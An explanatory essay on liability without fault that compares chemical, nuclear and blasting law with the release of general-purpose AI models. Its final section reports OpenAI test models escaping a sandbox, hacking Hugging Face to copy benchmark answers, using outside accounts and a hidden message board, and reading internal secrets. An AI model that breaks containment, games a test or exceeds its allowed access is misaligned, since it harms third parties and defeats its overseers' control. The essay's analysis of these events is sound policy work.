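# Liability without fault for general-purpose AI models, and how to decide which models are hazardous

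## What do liability without fault and "general-purpose model" mean?

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever caused the injury. Under its ordinary rule, negligence, people pay only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A few dangerous activities fall under liability without fault, which means people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. For example, a firm that blasts rock near houses must pay for the walls it cracks even if its crew did everything right.

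A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on very broad data so that it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into their products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. If such a model contributes to an injury in the United States, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to its developer, according to the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan would largely keep it that way, but most scholars who have written on AI liability want stricter liability. The dispute depends partly on what an injured person has to prove under each rule, and partly on what a developer hands over when it releases a model.

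### One gas leak under four rules

Suppose a company stores chlorine in a tank beside a row of houses. A valve cracks, gas drifts into the nearest house, and the woman who lives there spends a week in hospital with damaged lungs.

**Negligence.** Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model instruction for the state's juries, she must prove that the company was negligent, that she was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury compares the company's conduct with what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. She has a case if the company skipped its inspections, but she bears the loss if it inspected on schedule and the crack was too fine for anyone to find. A judge must also accept that the company owed her a duty of care. This is easy to establish for a chemical store next to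 houses, but harder when the harm comes through someone else's wrongdoing, because California courts generally find no duty to guard against third parties unless the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer.

**Strict liability.** Here the inspections stop mattering. The English version goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case from the 1860s in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Justice Blackburn ruled that a person who collects on his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". American states have a related rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which California calls ultrahazardous. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2025), the neighbour must show four things:

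- the company was carrying on such an activity;
- she suffered harm;
- the harm was of the kind one would expect from that activity's risk;
- the activity was a substantial factor in causing it.

The judge applies legal tests to decide whether storing chlorine qualifies for liability without fault. The third item limits that liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If the lorry delivering the chlorine backs over the claimant's bicycle, she must prove negligence, because the damage has nothing to do with the dangers of chlorine.

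Strict liability still leaves the company some defences. Blackburn would have excused a defendant if the neighbour caused the escape, and perhaps if an act of God did. The legal website legalfly.in lists other defences that courts recognise under the English rule, including the victim's consent and the act of a stranger outside the defendant's control. So if a burglar opened the valve, the company might owe nothing. American law can also consider the victim's own carelessness. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, a chapter for law students, gives comparative negligence as its example of a defence to strict liability.

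**Absolute liability.** Indian law allows hazardous enterprises none of the exceptions available under *Rylands*. In the mid-1980s, soon after the far worse gas disaster at Bhopal, oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a factory in Delhi, killing one person and putting several others in hospital. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, decided in December 1986, the Supreme Court of India held that a hazardous enterprise is "strictly and absolutely liable" to everyone its accident affects. Legal Wires quotes the passage ruling out the exceptions in its *Case Study* (2022). The duty is also non-delegable, meaning the enterprise cannot pass it to a contractor, according to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. Under this rule, the burglar's involvement would not defeat the neighbour's claim. Some writers use "absolute" loosely to mean "strict", but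 the distinction matters for AI because misuse by a stranger is one of the main things people fear from a capable model.

**Product liability.** Under this rule, the neighbour sues a different defendant, the company that made or sold the valve. She doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but she must show that the valve was defective. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) covers manufacturing flaws, design flaws, and inadequate instructions or warnings. For a manufacturing flaw, under the Council's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), she must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the valve, that the flaw was there when the valve left the defendant's possession, and that it was a substantial factor in harming her. An air bubble in the metal counts as a flaw, however well the foundry was run. She can sue even though she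 never bought the valve, because California extends the rule to bystanders. The maker has a complete defence if it can prove that an unforeseeable abuse or alteration of the valve after sale was the sole cause of the injury.

A design flaw is harder to establish, because every valve in the line shares it. One Californian test, in the Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. Another test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This second test reintroduces much of negligence, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay hostile to strict liability, concedes in a later note. Product liability is therefore only partly strict. It may not cover AI models at all, because it applies to products and leaves services to negligence. *Tort Law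 and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little case law on whether software is a product. The usual answer appeared to be no, except for software inside a physical object. Two years later, Ramakrishnan still regarded the question as open in every state.

Under all four rules the neighbour has to prove causation, so neither the chlorine company nor the valve maker becomes an insurer of everyone nearby. If her lungs were already failing, she must show that the gas did the damage she is claiming for. In a blasting case that Open Casebook reprints, the Dyer family sued a drilling company over damage to their property. The court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities but did not award the Dyers damages. It sent the case back because the parties still disagreed about whether the blasting had caused the damage.

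Her damage must also be of a kind that the law recognises. Suppose the police close the street and a bakery around the corner loses a week's sales. Lawyers call this purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to a person or physical damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* of 2019, quoted by the Judicial Council of California, the state's supreme court held that the defendant had no duty in negligence to guard against such losses. The standard American statement of strict liability for dangerous activities likewise refers to harm to "the person, land or chattels of another" (chattels are movable property), so dropping the fault requirement does not by itself help the baker.

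### How a model reaches its users

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Ramakrishnan gives y = 3x + 1 as an example of one of the simplest. A modern AI model is also a function, but in place of the 3 and the 1 it has a vast array of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters.

A training program sets those numbers. The developer first collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, secures the computing power, chooses an architecture (the layout that organises the weights) and starts with more or less random weights. The program then repeatedly shows the model the beginning of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Engineers measure training compute, the total computation used, in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations). The resulting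 model is good only at continuing a text. It is also largely opaque, because its weights don't record human choices the way lines of code in a traditional program do.

Fine-tuning makes the model useful by changing its weights through further training on extra data. In the simplest version, people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Ramakrishnan credits training with automatic checks for most of the recent leap in mathematics and programming.

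Developers use the same technique to make a model refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on making weapons. These safeguards are stored in the model's weights, so further fine-tuning can remove them. Other safeguards are separate from the model, including software that screens for suspicious requests, identity checks, and the ability to close accounts. These external safeguards work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls.

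How a model is released therefore matters. Most frontier developers, those with the most capable models, keep their models' weights private. Users reach the model through a website, and other companies' software sends it requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). A customer may be able to order a fine-tuned copy through the API, but the developer can still monitor that copy and cut off access to it. Ramakrishnan judges this protection substantial, though far from perfect.

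A developer that releases open weights posts the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download, copy and alter. A person with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers are trying to develop safeguards that can't be removed this way, but have not yet succeeded. Open release also benefits research, because outside scientists can examine the weights directly, which studying a model's inner workings usually requires, and it prevents a few large companies from being the only ones with powerful systems. Structured access falls between open and closed release and gives vetted users more access than the public. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used this approach in 2026 when it gave a powerful model to certain parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly.

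After a developer releases a model, other companies build software around it, called scaffolding. This includes standing instructions, memory, tools such as a web browser or a command line, and loops that let the model act, look at the result and act again. With enough scaffolding, a chatbot becomes an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. Scaffolding doesn't change the model's weights, but it lets a model that could only describe a command run it. The company that puts the finished system to use is the deployer, which may be the original developer or a company the developer doesn't know about.

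Harm can also start before a developer releases a model. Developers run their strongest systems internally, and thieves may steal weights that a developer meant to keep private. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. No customer, modifier or outside deployer was involved.

### Where the comparison with a factory strains

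The chlorine store has one operator and one site. The harm chlorine does to lungs was well known before the valve cracked, and the gas was in the operator's own tank until it escaped.

A general-purpose model can cause many different kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan calls such models polymathic, because they work across so many fields, and protean, because the same model can serve as a conversation partner, a tool or an agent. A model that helps a nurse draft a discharge letter can also help someone look for holes in the hospital's software. The developer of a narrow model, such as one that steers a car, has to think through the ways driving can go wrong, but the list of ways a general-purpose model can go wrong has no obvious end.

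More people also stand between the developer and the injury, which van der Merwe and colleagues expect to make causation hard to prove. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the criminal used AI, let alone whose model it was. Intermediaries are not entirely new, since Rylands had to pay for the flooded mine even though the contractors he hired had built his reservoir badly. But the water was on his land when it broke out, whereas a developer that has released open weights no longer holds the copy of the model that does the damage.

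A released model may also change, unlike chlorine that has left a plant. Other people can remove its safeguards, train it in a new specialty and give it tools its developer never tested it with. A model behind an API is more like the plant itself in this respect, because the developer oversees it and can switch it off.

### The case of A, B and C

A hypothetical case with invented figures can be used to test the rules. Developer A trains a general-purpose model with 6×10²⁵ FLOP and releases its weights. Company B downloads them and fine-tunes the model for security work with another 10²⁴ FLOP, one sixtieth of the compute A used. Company C builds B's version into an agent. A user of C's agent damages a hospital network, at a cost of $40 million.

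A is the developer here, B the modifier and C the deployer. A and B both shaped the weights, and C added the scaffolding without changing the weights. A cannot see or stop what the user is doing. The facts do not show that any of the three companies was careless. They also do not show how the $40 million divides between ruined equipment, lost data and interrupted work, or whether A's original model could have done the same damage without B's training and C's tools.

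## How did the law decide which industries must pay without fault?

Judges made the first rules by describing a kind of danger in general terms and then deciding, case by case, which activities fit the description. Legislatures later wrote lists of activities, chemicals and quantities. In 1986 India's Supreme Court announced a stricter rule for hazardous industry as a whole, but said little about which industries were hazardous. These methods can give different answers about the same chlorine tank near houses.

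### An unusual use of land

Justice Blackburn's version of the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* is broader than Lord Cairns's. Blackburn's examples of people who must pay include the owner of straying cattle, the man whose privy leaks into a neighbour's cellar and the owner of an alkali works whose fumes make a house unhealthy. When the case reached the House of Lords in 1868, Cairns agreed with Blackburn but spoke of a "non-natural use" of land. The mill owner had to pay for flooding the mine because he had brought the water onto his land. If it had collected there naturally and run downhill, the mine's operator would have had no complaint.

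People feared reservoirs at the time. In the House of Lords' decision in *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham recalled that dams had burst in 1852 and 1864. Cairns had advised on compensation after the second disaster.

The word "natural" soon proved hard to apply, because people put almost everything on an industrial site there. By 1913 judges were asking instead whether the defendant had made some special use of the land that increased the danger to others. In the case that settled this, someone had deliberately blocked a top-floor wash-basin and left the tap running, and the water damaged stock on a floor below. The claim failed because supplying water to a building is an ordinary use of land. In 1947 the House of Lords held that the dangerous thing must escape from the defendant's land. In 1994 it added that the defendant must have been able to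 foresee the kind of damage, so a tannery whose solvents had seeped into a water company's borehole owed nothing.

*Transco* shows how little of the rule remained. A pipe carrying water to a council block of 66 flats failed, nobody noticed for a long time, and the water washed away an embankment that supported a high-pressure gas main. The gas company made the main safe and asked the council to pay. Nobody had been negligent, and the Lords refused the claim. Under Bingham's restatement of the rule, the defendant must have done something that it knew, or should have known, would be exceptionally dangerous if there were an escape, however unlikely that was. The use of the land must also be quite out of the ordinary for that place and time. The council's water pipe met neither condition.

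A tank of chlorine beside houses might well meet both conditions. A neighbour whose lungs were damaged by a leak would probably still lose in England today, because Bingham confined the rule to damage to interests in land, which would cover her dead garden but not her injuries. His colleague Lord Hoffmann, quoted in the case summary *Rylands does not apply to Statutory Works*, concluded that all the intellectual effort judges and writers had spent on the rule "has brought forth a mouse". Bingham thought that few if any claimants in the previous 60 years had won on it alone.

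The Lords could have abolished the rule. Australia's highest court had absorbed it into negligence in 1994, partly because it believed that most people who could win under *Rylands* would win in negligence anyway. Bingham kept the rule because he thought liability without fault was fair in a small class of cases, and because Parliament might have passed statutes assuming the rule existed. But he would not extend it. He adopted Lord Goff's view, from the tannery case, that Parliament is generally the better body to impose strict liability for high-risk operations. A statute can identify the activities, so that "those concerned can know where they stand".

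### Six factors, then two

American courts divided over *Rylands* for decades. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s, but by the 1930s nearly half the states had adopted some form of it. In 1938 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, included a version in its Restatement of Torts. A Restatement summarises judge-made law and binds nobody until a court adopts it. This version covered "ultrahazardous" activities, meaning those that necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate and that were not a matter of common usage. The Institute's comments treated storing explosives as ultrahazardous in itself, according to a court opinion on the legal website Justia.

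The second Restatement, which the Institute published in final form in 1977, replaced this definition with "abnormally dangerous" and six factors for a judge to consider in section 520:

- how high the risk of some harm to people, land or goods is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether the activity suits the place;
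- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Judges consider the factors together, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Edwards v. Post Transportation Co* (1991), so the list is more a set of points to argue than a definition.

Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic study of law, illustrated the factors for liability without fault with the case of a balloonist who came down in a New York vegetable garden in 1822. A crowd ran to help and trampled the vegetables. The balloonist had not been careless, because nobody could then steer a balloon to a chosen spot. But the danger was serious, few people flew balloons, the city was a bad place to fly one, and the flight was only recreation. Every factor supported making the balloonist pay for the damage.

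Posner told this story in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), where the factors supported strict liability less clearly. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints most of the opinion. In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased rail tank car. Acrylonitrile is a flammable and highly toxic liquid used in making plastics and acrylic fibres. A week later the car began to leak in a switching yard just south of Chicago. About 4,000 gallons escaped, the authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the state ordered the railroad that ran the yard to clean up. The cleanup cost $981,022.75, which the railroad tried to recover from Cyanamid.

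The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. Posner and his colleagues reversed that ruling under the same section of the same Restatement. The law professor Alan Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, goes through both rulings factor by factor:

| Factor | Trial judge, 1987 | Posner, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Can care eliminate the risk? | Not completely | Very nearly; someone's carelessness caused this leak, and a well-maintained car is very unlikely to spill |
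| Does the activity suit the place? | No; the yard adjoined homes and the leak reached their water supply | Railway hubs are in cities, and longer detours can make accidents likelier |
| Is it common? | No; very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile | Did not apply this factor to the shipment |
| Do its dangers outweigh its value? | Yes, for the suburbs at risk | Touched on this only in passing |

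Posner had other reasons too. Acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd for hazard among the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes. If its shipper was strictly liable, so were the shippers of the 52 more hazardous materials, and perhaps those of the 72 less hazardous ones. Posner also thought the railroad had sued the wrong kind of defendant, because a chemical manufacturer is badly placed to plan train routes. Finally, he held that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous, and that a manufacturer does not engage in such an activity merely because its product becomes dangerous after leaving the premises, "even if the danger is foreseeable". That passage is likely to matter to any company that releases an AI model for others to use.

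Sykes thinks the result was sensible but doubts that the six factors identify the cases where strict liability does the most good. He would have preferred the narrower ground that the railroad was in the same line of activity as Cyanamid and had accepted the risk. The trial judge had rejected that argument, and Posner did not need to decide it.

The *Indiana Harbor* appeal was typical of how courts applied the doctrine. Gerald Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) reviewed roughly 100 decisions from the previous 35 years and found that claimants rarely succeeded. Although no single factor is formally required, dozens of courts rejected claims on the sole ground that reasonable care could deal with the risk. They also softened that factor, so that care only had to reduce a high risk to an acceptable level. Boston found that judges usually concluded that care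 was enough from a general sense of what precautions can do, rather than from evidence about the activity in the case.

The outcome depends largely on how a judge describes the activity. No amount of care makes a leaking underground petrol tank safe for the groundwater, but a careful company can store petrol in a sound tank. Boston found that most courts chose the broader description, under which care seems sufficient. The chlorine store could win if the judge asks whether firms can generally store chlorine safely, since they may be able to, but lose if the judge asks whether anyone could have found a crack as fine as the one in this valve, since no one could. Precedent does not settle the question either. Posner cited several cases that held storers of dangerous chemicals strictly liable, and explained that a storer has more control than a shipper. But notes to the Illinois Courts' jury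 instructions mention a failed claim over a warehouse full of highly flammable chemicals.

Explosives are the clearest example of an activity that still carries liability without fault. In a blasting case that Open Casebook reprints, New York's highest court overruled its own precedent and made blasters liable without proof of negligence. The court had previously feared that such a rule would stop people from developing their land. It now reasoned that nobody was asking the builders to stop, and that the dispute was over who should pay for the damage, "the person who engaged in the dangerous activity or the innocent neighbor". Posner's reading of the factors supports the same rule. Explosives are dangerous even when handled carefully, and a demolition firm that must pay for every cracked wall has a reason to consider a wrecking ball instead.

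Section 20 of the third Restatement (2010) cut the six factors to two. It treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if the activity is not one of common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The activity's value to the community no longer counts directly. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, calls the earlier list "spongy and indeterminate" and welcomes the change, but argues that the Institute's reasons would justify wider liability than its rule allows.

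One of those reasons explains the exemption for common activities. Drivers endanger one another more or less equally, so each gets something in return for the risk that the others impose on him, while a blaster's neighbours do not. The Institute also reasoned that by the time an activity has become common, people have usually stopped doubting whether it is acceptable. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2024) calls the exemption a serious policy mistake and argues that applying strict liability to common dangerous activities would reduce the harm from accidents. His objection is strongest for an activity that spreads quickly without becoming safer, because under section 20 its operators could escape strict liability just as they began to endanger more people.

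### India drops the exceptions

The lawyer M.C. Mehta had asked India's Supreme Court to close the Shriram company's plants in Delhi as a danger to the neighbourhood. In December 1985, while his petition was pending, oleum gas escaped from one of the plants, and two legal organisations applied to the court for compensation on behalf of the victims.

Chief Justice P.N. Bhagwati explained the new rule in the Supreme Court of India's *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1986). He noted that *Rylands* had exceptions, including acts of strangers and some activities that a statute authorises, and then declined to follow *Rylands* at all. He wrote that it dated from the nineteenth century, before hazardous industries had become a necessary part of economic development, and that India no longer needed "the crutches of a foreign legal order".

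He also gave practical reasons. People who live near a plant cannot work out which process or substance hurt them, and only the enterprise has the resources to discover hazards and warn about them. He added that the law should presume that a company may run a dangerous business for profit only if it absorbs the cost of accidents as one of its overheads. These arguments support dropping the proof of negligence more strongly than they support dropping the exceptions. Victims' difficulty in identifying what hurt them does not explain why the company should pay for sabotage. The argument about overheads comes closer to explaining it, since a firm that stores a poisonous gas can expect that somebody may one day release it deliberately.

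English judges had sometimes treated a use of land that benefited the whole community as too ordinary for *Rylands* to apply, and the second American Restatement counted social value in the defendant's favour. Bhagwati instead treated a developing economy's need for hazardous industry as a reason for a stricter rule. He also protected workers inside the factory, whom the English rule would have excluded because it required the danger to escape from the defendant's land. But he defined a hazardous industry only as one that poses a potential threat to the health and safety of its workers and neighbours. That definition plainly covers a chlorine store, but read literally it could also cover a bakery with a gas oven.

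In the most unusual part of the judgment, Bhagwati held that compensation must reflect the "magnitude and capacity of the enterprise" so that it deters. A larger and more prosperous company must therefore pay more, though he gave no formula. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of compensation, because two people with identical injuries would receive different sums if a large company injured one and a small company injured the other. It resembles a fine that the state hands to the victim. The rule makes sense as a deterrent, because a sum that would ruin a small firm might not change how a large one behaves.

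The court awarded the Delhi victims nothing. It had only four days to write the judgment after the hearing ended, and it left open whether a private company could face this kind of constitutional claim. It told a legal aid board to bring ordinary lawsuits for the victims within two months. This left later judges room to doubt the rule. The court referred to the capacity principle in the Bhopal litigation, according to InforMEA, but in 1989 it approved an overall settlement of $470 million because it considered the sum just, equitable and reasonable. In 1991 Ranganath Misra, who had sat on the *Mehta* bench and was by then chief justice, described the rule as essentially obiter, meaning a remark that did not decide the case and that later courts need not follow.

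The court removed most of that doubt in 1996. Chemical companies in Rajasthan had produced toxic sludge and largely ignored court orders to control and store it. According to InforMEA, the judges applied *Mehta*, found the rule suited to Indian conditions, and endorsed the polluter-pays principle, under which the polluter bears the cost of preventing and repairing damage. In 2002 the court considered whether the act of a stranger was a defence. A cyclist had died on a live wire lying across a wet road, and the state electricity board blamed a man who had tapped its line to steal power. The court cited both *Rylands* and *Mehta* and rejected the defence.

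Parliament has also accepted liability without fault in this field. The National Green Tribunal Act 2010 requires India's environmental tribunal to apply the no-fault principle when it compensates accident victims. The law firm Kachwaha & Partners maintains in *Product Liability In The AI Era* (2024) that only legislation can create strict liability in India, relying on a 1977 Supreme Court decision about motor accidents. The firm does not address *Mehta*, which came nine years later, and such a general claim is hard to reconcile with the 1996 ruling. But the firm's caution is reasonable for an industry that no court has yet called hazardous.

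### Lists and quantities

The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 follows the approach Lord Goff preferred. An annex lists the occupational activities whose operators must pay for environmental damage even without fault. They include running industrial plants that need a pollution permit, managing waste, transporting dangerous goods, releasing genetically modified organisms, and making, storing or using dangerous chemicals. Operators of unlisted activities pay only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault. Most entries refer to other EU laws, so a company can often tell from the permits it already needs whether it is covered.

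The list determines which operators face the stricter rule, but that rule is fairly mild. Operators are liable to public authorities for harm to protected nature, water and soil. Private victims, such as a neighbour whose lungs are damaged, get no claim under the directive. An operator doesn't bear the cost if it proves that a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures. Member states may also excuse an operator that was not at fault and either kept to its permit or could not have known of the danger, given the science of the time.

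India's Public Liability Insurance Act 1991 treats a substance as hazardous only above an amount that the central government has notified for it. If an accident with such a substance injures someone other than an employee covered by the workers' compensation scheme, the owner must pay a fixed sum, and the victim need not prove neglect. The Act defines the owner as whoever owns the substance, or controls its handling, at the time of the accident. The payments were meant as quick relief and are small. Parliament originally set 25,000 rupees for a death. Victims can still sue for more, so a company that keeps its stock just under the notified quantity avoids the Act and its compulsory insurance but can still be held liable under *Mehta*.

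A separate limit for each substance leaves a gap, because a site could hold slightly less than the limit for each of ten poisons. The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 closes this gap by adding up the fractions of each limit that a site holds. Seveso regulates safety. It determines which sites must notify the authorities, adopt accident-prevention policies and, if they are large enough, write safety reports and emergency plans. Other laws decide who compensates the injured, but a liability rule could use the same arithmetic equally well.

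Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. The thresholds for the directive's lower tier are 10 tonnes of chlorine and 50 tonnes of ammonia. The operator divides each quantity by its threshold and adds the results:

6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

A total of 1 or more brings the site into the lower tier, even though it holds less than the limit of either gas. For the upper tier, whose thresholds are 25 and 200 tonnes, the sum is:

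6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365

The heavier duties therefore do not apply to the site. If the operator removed 2 tonnes of chlorine, the lower-tier total would drop to 0.9 and the site would no longer be covered by the scheme at all.

The operator calculates separate sums for health dangers, physical dangers such as fire and explosion, and environmental dangers. Chlorine and ammonia both count toward the health sum because both are toxic to breathe. The operator must use the largest quantities likely to be present at any one time across the whole site under its control, so splitting the chlorine between two sheds does not lower the sum.

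### Nuclear law names the operator

Nuclear law lists the facilities it covers and specifies who pays. The main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the operator of a "nuclear installation" liable. The term covers land-based reactors, plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, and stores of nuclear material. It does not cover a hospital's radioisotopes once they are ready for use. Small quantities can also fall outside the treaties where the risk is slight, though under the Vienna Convention a state may exclude them only within limits set by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

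Inside this boundary the operator is liable without fault, and it is the only party the victim can sue, a rule lawyers call channelling. If a faulty pump causes a reactor accident, the victim can sue the operator but not the pump's maker. The operator usually cannot recover the money from the maker, unless a contract allows it or an individual caused the damage on purpose. The operator is not liable for damage caused by war or insurrection, but it is liable for damage caused by ordinary sabotage.

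An operator who ships nuclear material generally remains liable for it until another operator takes responsibility. The original Paris Convention also allowed claims over stolen, lost or abandoned material for up to twenty years from the theft or loss. An operator can therefore be liable for harm that a stranger causes far from the plant. English judges have refused to extend liability without fault this far since the case of the blocked wash-basin.

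Channelling saves victims from having to find out which of many contractors made the mistake. It also protects suppliers, who might otherwise refuse to build reactors. It is part of a bargain that also includes insurance pools and, in many countries, a cap on the operator's liability. But suppliers who can't be sued have less reason to be careful, so the operator and the regulator have to supervise them.

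American law reaches a similar result differently. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to hold insurance and, after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", to waive their defences. Victims then have to prove only causation and damage. They can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays for the supplier's liability too. The waiver applies only if the accident is found to be severe enough to count as extraordinary, so the United States applies a hazard threshold to the accident as well as to the plant.

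### Certainty, adaptability and evasion

| Method | Can a company predict its position? | How does a new danger come in? | How might a company avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test (*Rylands*, the Restatements) | Often only after a court rules | A judge can apply the test at once | By arguing that care was enough, or that the activity is common |
| Hazardous-enterprise rule (*Mehta*) | Yes for a chemical works, less so for new industries | A judge can apply the rule at once | By arguing that the business is not hazardous |
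| Listed activities (EU directive) | Usually | The legislature amends the list | By arranging its work to fall outside an entry |
| Notified quantities (India's 1991 Act, Seveso) | Yes, with a set of scales | Officials or legislators add a substance and a number | By holding slightly less, or splitting stock between sites |
| Licensed installations (nuclear treaties) | Yes | States amend the treaties or their own laws | With difficulty, since the plant needs a licence |

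Under the general test, a court could have added a new industry to the abnormally dangerous category in any year since 1977, but this adaptability is largely theoretical. Boston found that the range of activities under strict liability had narrowed, and that even California, Alaska and Washington, the states most willing to apply the doctrine, had begun to retreat from it. Judges can move quickly, but they can also decide any case under negligence, and most prefer to. A legislature is slower, but it can add an industry without waiting for an accident. The EU, for example, added the underground storage of carbon dioxide to its liability list in 2009, when the industry barely existed.

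Quantity thresholds are the clearest tests and the easiest to sidestep. A company that wants to stay below a Seveso threshold can keep less chlorine on site and order more deliveries. This is partly what the regulator wants, since a smaller tank can poison fewer people, but it moves some of the danger onto the road, where Seveso does not apply. A company can also divide its stock between two sites, or between two firms with separate owners. Such manoeuvres achieve little under a general test, because the judge can look at what the company was really doing. The risk there is that the parties argue over how to describe the activity. After an accident, the defendant's lawyers can call it storing petrol while the claimant's lawyers call it leaking petrol.

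The methods can work together, as they do in India. A company that handles more than the notified quantity of a hazardous substance owes a small fixed payment almost automatically, and a court can still apply *Mehta* to a company of any size. The threshold makes simple cases cheap to resolve, and companies have less reason to stay just below it because a court can still hold them liable there.

Lists and quantities suit chemicals and nuclear fuel because the danger of these materials rises with an amount that an inspector can measure. A tonne of chlorine in one tank is about as poisonous as a tonne in the next, so a limit in tonnes tracks the harm reasonably well, even though it ignores the quality of the valves. The materials are also kept at a known site, so the inspector knows where to go and who lives within reach of a leak. Finally, an operator controls them and can repair the valve,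 reduce the stock or close the plant. Without that control, channelling liability to the operator would make little sense, because the only party that paid would be unable to prevent the accident.

Some entries on the EU's list lack one or more of these features. A lorry full of solvent has no fixed address, though someone is in control of it. Genetically modified organisms differ most from a chlorine tank. They can spread and multiply after release and can't be recalled, so a threshold in tonnes would mean little for them. EU law instead requires a company to get consent before releasing the organism, and the consent identifies both the activity and the operator responsible for it.

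## Would a court treat a general-purpose model as abnormally dangerous?

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether an AI developer was engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity. An American court would probably say no if the developer had only released a model and a stranger misused it. The claim is stronger if the developer runs a dangerous model itself and loses control of it, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

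A judge would first have to decide which activity to assess. Posner held in the acrylonitrile case that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous, and a model resembles a substance in that respect. Its developer trains it, tests it inside the company and releases it, and then other people use it. A court could assess any of these activities, which differ in who controls them, how many people do them and what can go wrong.

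### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models, datasets and code. In early July 2026 OpenAI began using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure their full ability, the company left off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and used versions that refused fewer requests. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published an account of what followed, and it expanded the account a week later.

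The models worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. They could install software packages only through Artifactory, a program that fetched them from outside and kept copies. Artifactory had a security flaw unknown to its maker. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the models found the flaw on 9 July and used it to get out. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Two days later they broke into its live systems, using stolen login details and other unknown flaws, and copied the answers from its database.

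*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI released in August. The company's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. During the attack they used four accounts on four other online services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

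Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, describing about 17,000 actions that needed little or no human direction. In its July statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. But the California Attorney General's November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack.

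OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on 13 May its agents took over two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers found evidence that this was part of the July attack. Around the end of May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to the same board and decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

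Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three companies' systems since April, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American tort law already had a suitable rule. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, compares advanced AI to blasting and to handling nuclear waste. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If some risk remains whatever developers do, Porcaro sees no reason to make victims prove that the developers did too little.

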